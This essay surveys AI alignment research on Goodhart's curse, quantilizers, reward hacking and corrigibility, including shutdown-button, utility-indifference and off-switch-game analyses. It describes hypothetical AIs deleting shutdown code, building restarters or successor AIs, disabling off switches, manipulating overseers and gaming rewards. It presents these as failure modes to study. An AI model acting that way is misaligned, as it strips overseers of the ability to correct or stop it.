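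Arbital's *Patch resistance* extends the idea to any problem likely to reappear elsewhere after a simple fix. It gives two main causes, the first of which is instrumental convergence. An AI that can rewrite itself may delete its shutdown code, because it can achieve nearly any goal better if it keeps running. If the programmers penalize the deletion, the AI can write a program that restarts it after each shutdown. If they penalize running after a shutdown, it can build another AI to carry on the work. The second cause, which the heroin story illustrates, is that what people want is too complicated for a few rules to capture.

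Yudkowsky compared this with an episode from the history of AI. Burglars set off burglar alarms, but so do earthquakes, so an alarm suggests a burglar unless there has just been an earthquake. Researchers who tried to express such reasoning in formal logic had to keep adding more intricate rules for special cases. Bayesian networks, which represent causes and their probabilities, later handled all these cases compactly. The comparison illustrates what endless patching is like, but it also gives some reason for hope, because the patching ended once somebody found the right representation.

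Yudkowsky doubted that an AI that had learned some human values would work out the rest. A system clever enough to prove Fermat's Last Theorem by itself could probably work out Gödel's theorem without special help, because mathematical ability seems to have a common core. Human values may have no such core, so an AI that has learned that people do not want heroin may still propose to put everyone in a pleasant simulation.

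Christiano agreed that adding penalties to a flawed goal was hopeless, but he saw this as a reason not to build that kind of AI. He expected sensible researchers to avoid explicitly defined goals, so he was inclined to say that nearest unblocked strategies would not be a problem. Yudkowsky replied that even Christiano's approval-based agents would probably turn out to maximize something over a rich space once somebody worked out their design.

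Developers have since moved towards goals that nobody writes out by hand. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), they train a language model to score well with a reward model, a second program trained on human judgments to grade answers. According to *Reward Bias Substitution*, a 2026 paper on fixing such rewards, corrections aimed at a single bias redirect optimization pressure, so patches can still move the problem. This supports Yudkowsky's narrower point that an AI can exploit a learned goal as well as a written one. It does not settle whether some other design could avoid maximizing such a score.

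### Goodhart's Curse

Yudkowsky also had a statistical explanation for why a hard search finds the flaws in a goal. Arbital's *Goodhart's Curse* combines two older ideas. Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. IBM once paid programmers for each line of code, which gave them a reason to write more lines than the program needed. The optimizer's curse is that someone who picks the option with the highest estimated value should expect disappointment, because the highest estimates tend to be too high.

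Suppose an agent chooses among 1,000 options whose true values, V, follow the standard normal distribution, a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The agent sees only an estimate of each value, U = V + X, where X is an independent error with the same distribution. The estimates have a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41, and the highest of 1,000 normal draws is on average 3.24 standard deviations above the mean. The highest estimate therefore averages 3.24 × 1.41, or about 4.6. Since V and X vary equally, the option with that estimate has an expected true value of about 2.3 and an expected error of the same size.

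The agent gets half of what it expected, but it still does much better than by choosing at random, which would yield 0 on average. A participant in the discussion of *Goodhart's Curse and Limitations on AI Alignment* made the same point, that the optimizer's curse leads to disappointment but optimizing is still worthwhile. Considering more options also improves the result. With a million options, the expected estimate rises to about 6.9 and the expected true value to about 3.4.

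*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (2018) calls this effect regressional, the first of four kinds that Scott Garrabrant had distinguished. Arbital credits Garrabrant with a similar example, in which choosing the highest estimate remains the best strategy. Yudkowsky acknowledged that nobody had yet convincingly stated the conditions under which the curse applies. The name therefore covers both mild losses and disasters, and the severity depends largely on the kind of errors involved.

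An agent that picks the action with the highest estimated value can cause a disaster when some estimates are much less reliable than others. In Arbital's example, five actions are worth $10 each, and the estimates of their value have a standard deviation of $2. Five others are worth −$20 each, but their estimates have a standard deviation of $100. The agent will pick one of the bad actions about 90% of the time.

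Another way is for the errors to be heavy-tailed, meaning that they are occasionally enormous. Suppose the errors in the first example follow a Cauchy distribution, which also has a hump in the middle but produces far more extreme values. The largest of 1,000 such errors will typically be in the hundreds, while hardly any true value exceeds 3. The best-looking option is then nearly always the one with the largest error. Its expected true value is almost 0, about the same as that of an option chosen at random.

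Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved a general version of this in *Catastrophic Goodhart*. They studied the expected true value of options whose estimates exceed a threshold, as that threshold rises without limit. If the errors are independent of the true values and have sufficiently heavier tails, this expected value falls back to the average for all options. If the errors have light enough tails and true value has no upper limit, it keeps growing.

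Their result matters for RLHF because developers usually penalize the model for moving too far from its original behaviour. Developers measure the distance with KL divergence, which compares the probabilities the two versions give to the same outputs. With heavy-tailed errors, this penalty may not help. A model can behave normally almost all the time and very rarely give an answer with an enormous score. If one answer in 10,000 scores a million, it adds 100 to the average but barely changes the model's overall behaviour.

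To test whether real rewards had heavy tails, Kwa and colleagues scored 30,000 sequences of random text fragments with two reward models, and 16,000 sequences written by a language model with one of them. Most of the scores looked light-tailed, although one test was ambiguous. They also searched directly for text with extreme scores and found only small gains. These results are fairly reassuring about those two reward models. But Kwa and colleagues' favourable theorem requires the errors to be independent of true quality, which they thought was false in practice. They also warned that future rewards might have heavier tails.

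One remedy is to have the AI treat its goal as an uncertain estimate of what people want, and avoid actions whose value is unclear. Yudkowsky doubted that this would keep working as the AI learned more. Suppose designers define human values by some technical fact about human brains. A young AI knows little about brains, so it pays attention when people shout "stop". Later it scans a brain and finds that, by the definition, people most want heroin. The scan settles its uncertainty about how to apply the definition, so it has nothing more to learn from the shouting, even though the definition itself is wrong.

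### Stopping at good enough

Yudkowsky saw three possible ways to avoid edge instantiation, unless someone found a new one. Designers could give the AI goals that cover everything people care about, make it avoid large impacts, or limit how hard it optimizes, which he called mild optimization. Arbital's *Mild optimization* explains that a mild optimizer that has painted one car pink does not then try to improve the twentieth decimal place of its score. The page lists 13 other suggested names for the idea, including "good-not-great optimization" and "optimehzation".

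Capping the score is not enough. Suppose the AI gets 1 point if at least one car is pink and 0 otherwise. The AI can never be certain it has succeeded, and a plan with a 99.99% chance of success beats one with a 99.9% chance, so it may paint more cars in case something happens to the first. If turning all reachable matter into pink cars would make success even very slightly more likely, a maximizer will do it.

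A satisficer would accept any plan with, say, at least a 95% chance of success. Painting one car and stopping now qualifies, but so does converting the galaxy, because its 99.999999% chance is also above 95%. A satisficer may also turn itself into a maximizer. Stuart Armstrong's post "Satisficers want to become maximisers", listed on LessWrong's *Mild Optimization* page, raised this problem in October 2011, well before Arbital.

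A satisficer can fail even without rewriting itself. It needs a procedure to propose plans, and that procedure may rank them by something else, such as how little disk space they take up. If an extreme plan ranks first, the satisficer considers it before the sensible plan and accepts it. Measuring effort does not solve the problem either. Yudkowsky pointed out that a clever enough person who gets tired of a job might build an AGI to do it, because that is less work. An AI could also build another AI to do its job and still be measured as making little effort.

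A low-impact AI has a different fault if it tries to make its side effects as small as possible, because it is still a maximizer. After reaching an acceptable level of impact, it will keep looking for strange ways to reduce the measure further. If the measure has a subtle flaw, the AI will find it this way. Yudkowsky wanted an AI that gets its impact fairly low and leaves it there, so that an imperfect measure might still work.

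But a mild optimizer without an impact measure could also be dangerous, since an easy plan can have enormous effects. Yudkowsky's preferred design therefore combined a small task, low impact and mild optimization. He insisted that designers make each part as safe as they could on its own, and rely on the others only to guard against mistakes they had not found.

### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor, a researcher at MIRI, proposed the most precise version of mild optimization, the quantilizer. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) describes it. A quantilizer starts with a trusted distribution of actions, such as the things a human might do in the same situation. It ranks these actions by expected utility, keeps the top fraction q, and picks one of them at random in proportion to the original probabilities. If q is 1, it imitates the human, and as q approaches 0, it becomes a maximizer that chooses among things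 the human might have done.

Suppose q is 0.01. The actions in the top 1% originally had a total probability of 0.01, and now they must add up to 1, so each becomes 100 times as likely. No action can gain more than that. Therefore, for any hidden cost that is never negative,

expected cost of the quantilizer ≤ (1/q) × expected cost of the trusted distribution.

If a human would cause a disaster one time in a million, the quantilizer will cause one at most one time in 10,000. This holds even if every disastrous action has a top score, in which case a maximizer might choose one every time. It also holds without anyone knowing which actions are disastrous.

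Taylor also proved that no other method gets a higher expected utility under the same limit on cost. A commenter on *Explained Simply Quantilizers* thought this was the important part of the work. Keeping an AI close to some safe behaviour is a common idea, and the KL penalty in RLHF does something similar. Taylor showed which way of doing it is best when designers know nothing about the hidden cost except that the trusted behaviour keeps it low on average.

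A small example from *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) shows how much the choice of q matters, although the paper uses it for another purpose. A language model has three possible answers to a question. It normally gives a good answer 49% of the time, a mediocre one 49% of the time and a bad one 2% of the time. Their true acceptability is 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4. But the reward also responds to a superficial feature of the bad answer, so it scores them 0.62, 0.48 and 0.64. A maximizer would always give the bad answer. A quantilizer with the same flawed reward would do as follows:

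| Fraction q | Chance of the bad answer | Average acceptability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (imitation) | 2% | 0.74 |
| 0.5 | 4% | 0.88 |
| 0.1 | 20% | 0.80 |
| 0.02 or less | 100% | 0.40 |

Some selection is useful here because the reward correctly prefers the good answer to the mediocre one. Too much selection is as bad as maximizing. To choose q well, the designer needs to know roughly how often the trusted distribution produces something bad that scores highly.

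Yudkowsky thought quantilizers might be a step towards mild optimization that lasts. A quantilizer hands its job to a maximizer at most 1/q times as often as the trusted distribution would, while a satisficer has no such limit. But that can still be too often. If a human would delegate the job to a maximizer once in 1,000 times, a quantilizer with q of 0.01 might do so 10% of the time.

The guarantee also limits the probability of good actions. If a human would come up with a brilliant plan once in a billion tries, the same quantilizer will choose it at most once in 10 million. Yudkowsky objected that if a good long-run future is very unlikely by default, a quantilizer will tend to fall short of it. This is a serious drawback for using one to perform a pivotal act, which would almost certainly need a plan that people rarely think of.

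Repeated use weakens the guarantee further. Suppose a disaster requires six particular choices in a row, and a human would make each of them independently 1% of the time. The human would cause the disaster once in a trillion attempts. If the dangerous choice always had the highest score, a quantilizer with q of 0.01 would make it at every step, and the disaster would become certain. Designers could apply the rule once to the whole sequence of choices, which restores the factor of 100. But then the quantilizer can select only among whole sequences that the human might produce, so it gains much less from each choice.

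It may also be hard to find a distribution safe enough to trust. Small decisions can have very large unforeseen effects. A person's ordinary actions might do a lot of hidden harm that is balanced by equal hidden good, and a quantilizer could increase the harm without keeping the good.

Ryan Carey's post *When to use quantilization* considers the part of an action's value that the written score leaves out, and assumes that human demonstrations do reasonably well on this hidden part on average. If the hidden part can be terrible but never wonderful, quantilizing gives the best guarantee. If it can be wonderful but only moderately bad, either maximizing the score or imitating the human gives a better guarantee. If it has no limit in either direction, only imitation gives any guarantee. Carey thought the last case was the best model of an AI acting freely in the world, and was unsure whether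 any very important tasks were limited enough for quantilizers.

In *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, Carey (2019) also tried quantilizers on three simple games with deliberately flawed scores. One score rewarded a car for being far to the right, and an agent trained to maximize it stayed on the right-hand hill instead of going to the finish line. Another rewarded a one-legged robot for leaning forward, and the maximizing agent fell over. In a pinball game, the maximizing agent trapped the ball between two bumpers, where it could score indefinitely. Carey had counted this as cheating.

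Quantilizers trained on human play did better than these agents in all three games. Compared with plain imitation, the quantilizer with q of 0.01 did clearly better at hopping, but quantilizers did somewhat worse with the car and at pinball, the only game for which the theory gave any guarantee. The experiment is good evidence against maximizing a bad score, but weak evidence that quantilizing is better than imitating people.

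Nobody has settled how to turn a large trained model into a quantilizer, either. In a discussion in Forethought's newsletter, someone who helped develop a proposal for risk-averse AIs said that quantilizers were "a cool idea" but that how to train one was an open problem.

### Over-optimization in trained models

Researchers now usually discuss these failures as reward hacking, in which a model gets a high reward without doing what its developers wanted. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, reports that higher rewards typically go with better answers early in training. As training pushes the model towards outputs unlike those the reward was based on, this connection breaks down and the score comes to depend mostly on superficial signs of quality. The model rarely fails at the task completely. More often it learns to produce outputs that look good to whatever is grading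 it. This is a much less extreme result than molecular smiley faces, but it follows the same logic.

Developers can also over-optimize without any further training. In best-of-N selection, a model produces N answers and a reward model picks the one with the highest score. This limits optimization much as a quantilizer does, because only the N sampled answers can be chosen. Taking the best of 100 therefore makes any answer at most 100 times as likely as it would be in a single sample. But the limit gets looser as N grows, and selection still favors answers that the reward model mistakenly scores too high.

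*Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) tested this method on models that control robots from camera images and written instructions. As N grew, the method increasingly selected candidates whose predicted scores were too optimistic. With N at 75, the researchers then tried a softer rule that chose at random among the candidates but favoured those with higher scores. Without selection, the robot completed 43.8% of tasks safely. Good settings of the softer rule raised this by about 8 or 9 percentage points, but a very soft setting lost most of the gain.

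The table above shows this pattern, since both too much and too little selection did worse than an intermediate amount. The researchers called the softer rule "a modest mitigation" because no single setting was best for both safe completion and safety violations under every kind of error. They also reported that similar hedging reduces reward hacking in language models, citing earlier work such as *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025).

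Another remedy still searches for the highest score but makes the score more pessimistic. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) observes that a reward model is accurate mainly on typical answers, and proposes subtracting a penalty that is small for typical answers and large for unusual ones. An unusual answer then needs a much higher reward to be chosen. This resembles Arbital's conservative concepts, and Yudkowsky's objection to relying on an AI's uncertainty also applies to it, because a wide enough search may find a bad answer that receives only a small penalty.

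Softer selection and pessimism help little when the reward contains almost no information about what people want. *Better Call Reward* (2026) trained a legal reasoning model on a reward for surface features of its answers. Over about 15,000 reward calculations, that reward rose from −0.5 to 1.7, while a measure of the true reward stayed close to zero. The two were almost uncorrelated throughout. Stopping early would have saved some computing time without making the model any better at law.

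## Corrigibility

A flawed goal would matter much less if developers could always notice the flaw, stop the AI and fix it. But an AI that maximizes almost any goal has a reason to prevent this, since it expects to achieve less of that goal if people turn it off or give it a different one. Yudkowsky and his colleagues called an AI corrigible if it cooperates with such corrections anyway.

The idea of corrigibility is slightly older than Arbital. In May 2014 Yudkowsky asked on Facebook for help naming it, and Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, suggested "corrigible reasoning", using an existing word that means "correctable". MIRI announced a paper on corrigibility on October 18, 2014, about three months before work on Arbital began. The paper appeared at a workshop in Austin, Texas, in January 2015.

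*Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) sets four minimum conditions for a corrigible agent. The agent must at least tolerate, and preferably help with, its programmers' attempts to change it or turn it off. It must not manipulate or deceive them. It should repair safety measures such as a shutdown button if they break, or at least report the damage. When it rewrites itself or builds other agents, it must preserve people's ability to correct it, so any agents it builds have to be corrigible too. Soares and colleagues thought failing to get this behaviour was reason enough to abandon a project.

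Arbital's *Corrigibility* page repeats much of the paper of the same name, including some of its examples, but changes the conditions for corrigibility. It adds that the agent must not hide its thought processes from its programmers. It also makes repairing the shutdown button part of a stronger, optional form of corrigibility, because people might prefer an AI that stays passive about its own shutdown to one that tries to be helpful. Arbital's main contribution was to split the subject into separate problems and name them. Two of these, the hard problem of corrigibility and the problem of fully updated deference, are about whether an AI can doubt itself in the right way. The *Corrigibility* page was never finished, and its list of open problems still contains the author's reminder to explain utility indifference.

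The paper and the page both reject the obvious solution of penalizing the AI for deceiving people or blocking the button. As with other patches, the AI would look for the nearest unblocked strategy. Even if it found none, its programmers would have built a machine that looks for ways to harm them. Soares and colleagues compared this to fixing a toaster that burns bread by adding a cooling element to counteract the heating coil, when the sensible fix is to redesign the toaster.

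### Paying an agent to accept shutdown

To make the problem small enough for mathematics, Soares and colleagues considered an agent with a shutdown button. They wanted a utility function that met five requirements:

1. The agent shuts down if someone presses the button.
2. It has no reason to prevent the button from being pressed.
3. It has no reason to press the button itself or get someone else to.
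4. It builds other agents only if they also obey shutdown commands.
5. Otherwise, it pursues its normal goal.

Suppose the agent expects a score of 10 if it continues working and 2 if people press its shutdown button, and there is a 50% chance that they will. Its expected score is 6. If disabling the button would lower its score by 1, the agent will disable it, because it then expects 9. In an approach called utility indifference, its designers add a bonus of 8 for shutting down. The agent then expects 10 whether or not people press the button, so disabling it would only lower its score to 9.

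The size of the bonus matters. With a bonus of 20, being shut down is worth 22, and the agent will try to make it happen. If it cannot reach the button, it might do something alarming so that its programmers press it. A fixed bonus of 8 is also right only while the agent's prospects stay the same. If the agent wins a lottery and now expects 50 from continuing, shutdown is still worth only 10, and it has a strong reason to resist. The designers therefore need a rule that recalculates the bonus:

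bonus = expected normal score if nobody presses the button − expected shutdown score if somebody does.

The approach goes back to *Utility indifference* (Armstrong, 2010), which imagined a person with a finger on a detonator, ready to destroy an AI at the first sign of betrayal. A very intelligent AI could take control of the explosives or the person. Armstrong proposed making the AI indifferent to the explosion, so that it would have no reason to take control of either.

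Soares and colleagues proved that an agent with the recalculated bonus does shut down when someone presses the button, and will not give up any of its normal score to change the chance of that happening. But the same calculation removes any reason to keep the button working. Suppose the agent is writing software to control heavy machinery on a building site. Leaving out the code that makes the machines stop on command saves a little time and raises its expected normal score from 10 to 10.1. If someone then presses the button, the machines keep going and the shutdown score is −1,000, but the bonus rises to 1,010.1 to compensate. The agent still expects 10.1 after a shutdown, so it will leave out the code to gain 0.1 points, however dangerous that is.

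This failure is hard to repair because it follows from the fifth requirement. An agent that behaves exactly as its normal goal demands until someone presses the button cannot divert any effort to keeping shutdown possible. Designers would have to decide how much effort it should devote to this, and "as much as possible" is a bad answer because the agent might use enormous resources repeatedly checking that it could still shut down.

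The agent also plans as though nobody will ever press the button, which can give it a reason to have the button pressed. In the paper's example, a coin toss is worth 10 to the agent if it lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. The agent expects 5 if it just watches. But it could build an arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails. The button would then stay unpressed only after heads, and because the agent considers only cases where the button is unpressed, it would expect 10, as if the arm could make the coin land heads. An agent with more at stake might take wild gambles and arrange for its own shutdown whenever they fail.

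Arbital's *Utility indifference* describes several attempted improvements. In one, the agent assumes a 25% chance that the button will be pressed, whatever it does. If an asteroid has a 99% chance of hitting the Earth, this agent will promise to press the button if and only if the asteroid hits, and then calculate that the asteroid has only a 25% chance of hitting. Chris Olah and Jessica Taylor considered requiring the assumed probability to be correct for the action the agent chooses. But in the asteroid case, there may be no action that meets this requirement. If the agent assumes a 10% chance of a press, it plans to press the button when the asteroid hits, which makes the real chance 99%. If it assumes 99%, it prefers to press the button when the asteroid misses, which makes the real chance 1%, so it has to start again. Olah and Taylor instead proposed that the agent ignore any link between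 the button and its causes. Arbital's page suggests that this agent might end up treating the real world as nearly impossible.

Armstrong and Laurent Orseau had more success with a narrower problem they called interruptibility, which is whether a learning agent that people sometimes interrupt will learn to avoid interruptions. A Q-learner, one common type of agent, doesn't, because it values each situation by the best action available there and so ignores what happened when someone interrupted it. Another type, Sarsa, learns from the rewards it received and may start to avoid interruptions, but a small change to the algorithm fixes this. Some journalists reported that Armstrong and Orseau had solved the off-switch problem. But according to Arbital's page, these agents are safe only because they can't understand that they might be interrupted, and a general intelligence probably could.

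Later researchers have met more of the five requirements. *Human Control* (2023) describes a variant, causal indifference, that gives an agent reason to stay ready for shutdown and to avoid building agents that would disobey. But it reports that no algorithm had yet met all the criteria in the original paper's informal definition. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) offers a way to modify any goal so that it meets every requirement except the fourth, and an extension to address the fourth.

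Others have questioned the requirements themselves. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) drops the rule that an agent must never cause its own shutdown, because an agent whose actions would lead to a catastrophe should perhaps encourage people to stop it. It also requires obedience only in specified circumstances. This makes the problem more realistic, but somebody has to specify the circumstances, and an error could leave people unable to stop the agent when they most need to.

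All of this also assumes that "shutting down" has a clear meaning. If an AI is halfway through constructing a building, stopping every crane at once might injure people, and taking the building apart safely might need the AI to keep running for days. (Arbital's idea of abortable plans was partly an answer to this.)

### An agent that knows it is unfinished

One reader of Arbital's page on utility indifference complained that the method treated a symptom. The reader thought the point of corrigibility was a kind of intellectual humility, and that an agent that accepts shutdown because of a carefully balanced bonus isn't humble. Yudkowsky apparently shared this interest, because he had a separate page on humility.

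Arbital's *Hard problem of corrigibility* proposes an agent that thinks about itself the way its programmers do. It should believe that it is incomplete, that they may have made mistakes in building it, and that doing anything large or strange without asking them could be dangerous. If it calculates that some action would be extraordinarily good, it should suspect the calculation and check with the programmers. It should also let them make corrections themselves, rather than predict what they would change and do it for them.

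Corrigibility may have a simple central principle, even though human values are complicated. Aliens building an AI would presumably want it to accept correction in much the same way, whatever they valued, and so would an AI building another AI. If such a principle exists, designers might get all the separate forms of good behaviour from it, instead of writing separate rules for the shutdown button, honesty and successor AIs.

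MIRI's researchers have called corrigibility "anti-natural", because an agent built to pursue a goal does not normally reason this way. Making the agent uncertain about its goal is not enough, because it will account for its possible error by averaging over the possibilities, then trust the result and do whatever has the highest expected score. If its designers tell it that the right answer depends on what the programmers want, it has a reason to learn everything about them, in the extreme case by taking them apart molecule by molecule, and then act without consulting anyone again.

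Yudkowsky compared the belief he wanted a corrigible AI to hold with a decision theory puzzle called Death in Damascus. Death, who predicts people's choices very well, tells a traveller that they will die in whichever of two cities they choose. Taking the warning into account doesn't help, because Death has already predicted that too. Similarly, the AI would have to believe that any conclusion it reached about people's values would be wrong, even after allowing for this, and that the only good choice left was to let people switch it off. Yudkowsky did not know how to write this down for an AI, but he thought some unusual decision theories might be a place to start because they can represent the traveller's position.

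A reader asked what would happen if the AI started out thinking that nearly every possible mistake was catastrophic. It might then be too cautious to take its programmers apart, and would proceed in small steps until it knew more. That seems right if the AI counts harming the programmers among the likely catastrophes. But the AI would stay cautious only until it thought it knew enough, so its safety would depend on what it had concluded by then.

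Yudkowsky was also wary of relying on a principle that an AI had learned in training. An AI might seem corrigible while less intelligent than people, then apply the principle in unforeseen ways once it was more intelligent. He wanted designers to build in many specific safeguards, such as a reliable suspend button and conservative planning, and keep the general principle as a second line of defence.

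### The off-switch game

Some researchers thought that the right kind of uncertainty would make an AI accept shutdown. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes a robot that tries to maximize a human's utility function but doesn't know exactly what that function is. When considering an action, the robot can take it immediately without consulting the human, switch itself off, or announce the action and wait for the human to decide whether to switch the robot off.

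Suppose the robot thinks there is a 60% chance that the action is worth 10 to the human and a 40% chance that it is worth −10. Acting immediately has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2, and switching itself off is worth 0. If it waits, a rational human will allow the action when it is good and switch the robot off when it is bad. Waiting is therefore worth 0.6 × 10 = 6, so the robot does not disable the switch. It needs no extra reward for this, because a human reaching for the switch is evidence that the action is bad.

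Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that when the human is rational, waiting is never worse than the alternatives, and is strictly better if the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad. The advantage disappears as the robot becomes certain. If it is sure that the action is worth 10, waiting and acting are both worth 10.

If the human presses the wrong button 10% of the time, a robot that is certain gets 9 by waiting and 10 by acting, so it will bypass the human. An uncertain robot still gets about 5 by waiting, well above the 2 it gets by acting. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues gave the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone. It would be irresponsible to show the toddler an off switch, because the car knows quite well what it should do and the toddler has little idea when to stop it. Designers could make a robot defer more by making it less sure of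 everything, but a robot that is too unsure is not much use.

The human in the game can also see what the robot sees. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) drops this assumption and finds that even a robot helping a perfectly rational human sometimes does best by avoiding shutdown, because it may know something the human does not.

### Fully updated deference

MIRI's researchers had a more basic objection, which Soares and colleagues had already made in their paper. An AI that wants to satisfy people gives them opiates, and when they resist, it switches to stimulants. It will still stop them from turning it off, because its designers left out the possibility that people don't want to be drugged.

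Yudkowsky called the general difficulty the problem of fully updated deference. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) explains it with paperclips and staples, in a post on Scott Alexander's later blog. (CHAI is the Center for Human-Compatible AI, which Stuart Russell founded at Berkeley.) Suppose an AI has come to believe that people want the world full of either red paperclips or yellow staples, with a 50% chance of each. Filling the world with the right one scores 100 and the wrong one scores 0. People actually want neither, but if they switched the AI off and ran the world themselves, the AI thinks they would make enough of the right one to score 60. Its options look like this:

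| Option | Expected score |
|---|---|
| Pick one and fill the world with it | 50 |
| Let people switch it off | 60 |
| Stay on, find out which is right, then fill the world with it | 95 |

The last row includes an assumed 5-point penalty for finding out. If the AI had only the first two options, it would let people switch it off, as the off-switch game predicts, but with the third it will resist. Once it has found the answer, acting on it is worth 100 and shutdown is still worth 60, so it no longer has a reason to defer. Because the AI can predict this, it has a reason to protect its off switch before it has learned anything.

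Making the AI more uncertain doesn't help. If it had a million equally likely theories instead of two, letting people take over would look far better than guessing, which would be worth 0.0001, but finding out the answer would still be worth almost 100. Designers could try to make the AI believe that it can't learn the answer by watching people. But then people's choices would no longer be evidence of what is right, and the AI would have no reason to expect them to choose better than it would.

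Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had noticed part of this. They wrote that in their model, the human's decision is the robot's only source of information, and that a robot with other sources might disable the switch, learn what it needs and then decide.

Russell, who was one of them, objected in a reply to the post. He pointed out that staying on to observe is also an action, and that people might object to it, for example if the AI was blocking a railway line. Unless the AI was certain that they wouldn't, it should ask first. He also thought the example assumed its conclusion, because an AI can become certain that people want paperclips only if its designers gave every better theory a prior probability of zero, which nobody should do. He added that if the AI's final idea of human values were only slightly wrong, so that people got 99.9% of what they could have had, they would probably still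 be much better off than relying on their own efforts.

Yudkowsky answered that an AI would stop asking once it no longer expected to learn enough to justify asking, even if it was still uncertain. He believed that under any rule for learning human values that anyone could state at the time, the AI would by that point have settled on a goal whose pursuit would destroy everything people care about. A perfect rule would produce a good sovereign, which would be wonderful but still wouldn't let people shut it down. Because people couldn't shut the AI down, a single mistake in the rule would be permanent.

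Astral Codex Ten did not take a side, but suggested that the dispute depends on whether the AI could end up with an incorrigibly wrong idea of what people want. Russell's figure of 99.9% does not settle this, because it describes how much people lose, whereas designers can only try to make their description of human values nearly right. As the smiley faces showed, a small omission can lead to a very large loss when an AI maximizes that description. But Russell is right that the argument applies only to an AI that has ruled out the truth. If anyone could work out how to represent the theory that "people want something I haven't thought of", an AI that kept some probability on it would have a reason to go on listening.

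Carey had found similar problems in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017). In an assistance game like this one, where an AI tries to serve a human whose goals it has to infer, designers' errors could make the AI ignore shutdown commands. The paper also shows that a simple version of utility indifference is brittle. Neither method can be relied on to correct mistakes in its own setup, which is the main reason people want an off switch.

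### Christiano's broad basin

Christiano used the word in a much wider sense, in which respecting an off switch is only a small part. His June 2017 essay, also called *Corrigibility*, describes AI systems that help people find and fix their mistakes, keep them informed, help them clarify what they want and leave them in control of their resources.

His act-based agents need no special shutdown mechanism. If the overseer presses the shutdown button, such an agent turns off because the overseer wants it to. He thought even a rough model of people would be enough to predict this. He also expected judging whether a plan would mislead someone to be much easier than inventing a clever deception.

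Christiano agreed with Yudkowsky that if an AI accepts correction only because it shares its overseer's long-term values, a slight difference in those values can turn the two into adversaries. He thought this could happen in assistance games too. But he expected an agent that wants to satisfy its overseer to behave differently. Even if it understood the overseer imperfectly, it would know that the overseer wants it to improve, so it would help correct itself and build successors that are at least as easy to correct. Christiano therefore described corrigibility as a "broad basin of attraction", where an AI that starts out close enough will move towards good behaviour, so designers would not have to get everything exactly right at the start.

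Whether this is true depends on what "close enough" means. A small change to an AI's design or training could cause a large change in how corrigible it is. One critic suggested that an AI could be very hard to knock off course and still have no path of small steps to full corrigibility, because full corrigibility might need a different kind of mind. Christiano acknowledged that some small changes would push an AI out of the basin, and that learned corrigibility could fail in situations unlike those in training. He proposed training agents on deliberately difficult cases to reduce this risk.

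Christiano partly agreed with Yudkowsky about the hard problem of corrigibility. He shared the intuition that corrigibility is simple in some sense, and gave about even odds that people could state a clean concept of it in advance. But he didn't think they would need to turn it into a formula, because an AI could learn it along with other habits of good reasoning while people supervised the steps. He also expected plenty of evidence, long before superintelligence, about whether AI systems could predict their overseers well enough.

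### Corrigibility as the only goal

Max Harms, a MIRI researcher, proposed in 2024 that developers should train an AI to be corrigible and give it no other goal. The original paper was about adding corrigibility to an agent that already had another goal, and most of its difficulties came from the conflict between the two. For example, an AI that wants to cure cancer has a reason to resist being turned off before it succeeds. Harms's sequence of essays, which begins with *0. CAST* (for "corrigibility as singular target"), describes an agent that sees itself as a flawed tool and concentrates on helping a particular person or group, its principal, find and fix its flaws. It would work on a cure for cancer only because its principal asked it to. Potham and Harms (2025), in *Corrigibility as a Singular Target*, applied the proposal to foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind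 current AI systems.

This version handles the machinery example better than utility indifference does. An agent whose only aim is to keep its principal in control would have a reason to write the code that stops the machines, and no other goal to spend the time on. It would also have a reason to build corrigible successors.

The designers of a corrigible AI would have to explain what it means for people to be in control. An AI that tells its principal about a risk changes the principal's mind, and so does an AI that manipulates the principal. Harms considered this the hardest part of understanding corrigibility. He later wrote that conversations with other researchers had shown him flaws in his proposal and that parts of it needed a serious update. One critic thought Harms had turned corrigibility into an engineering problem, while another, after skimming the essays, thought it still needed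 a major theoretical breakthrough. In an October 2025 interview with Rob Wiblin, host of the 80,000 Hours podcast, Harms said that essentially no empirical work had followed.

MIRI's pessimism about alignment owes a lot to its own failure to solve corrigibility. *Why Corrigibility is Hard and Important* recalls a draft of the online material for Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The draft gave intuitions from this research as the real reason for their strong confidence that alignment is hard. Ten years of difficulty with one approach is reasonable evidence that the approach is hard, but weaker evidence about systems trained on examples of good behaviour, since the research was mostly about agents with explicit utility functions.

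### Guidelines and tests for trained models

AI companies now ask their models for something like corrigibility in ordinary language. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, tells them not to undermine legitimate human efforts to oversee, correct, retrain or shut them down. Claude may disagree, and may refuse to help with something it considers wrong, but it should not resist through lies, sabotage or escape. Anthropic's reason is that training is imperfect and could leave a model with bad values without the model knowing it. Arbital's pages proposed that a corrigible agent should believe something similar about itself. OpenAI's Model Spec, as revised in 2025, forbids its models from adopting self-preservation or shutdown avoidance as goals of their own.

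Anthropic also wants Claude to have good values and be useful, so its approach differs from Harms's. He has warned that when a constitution balances corrigibility against other goals, pursuing those goals may erode the corrigibility. The opposite risk is that a model with no values except obedience would have nothing to stop it from helping a bad principal.

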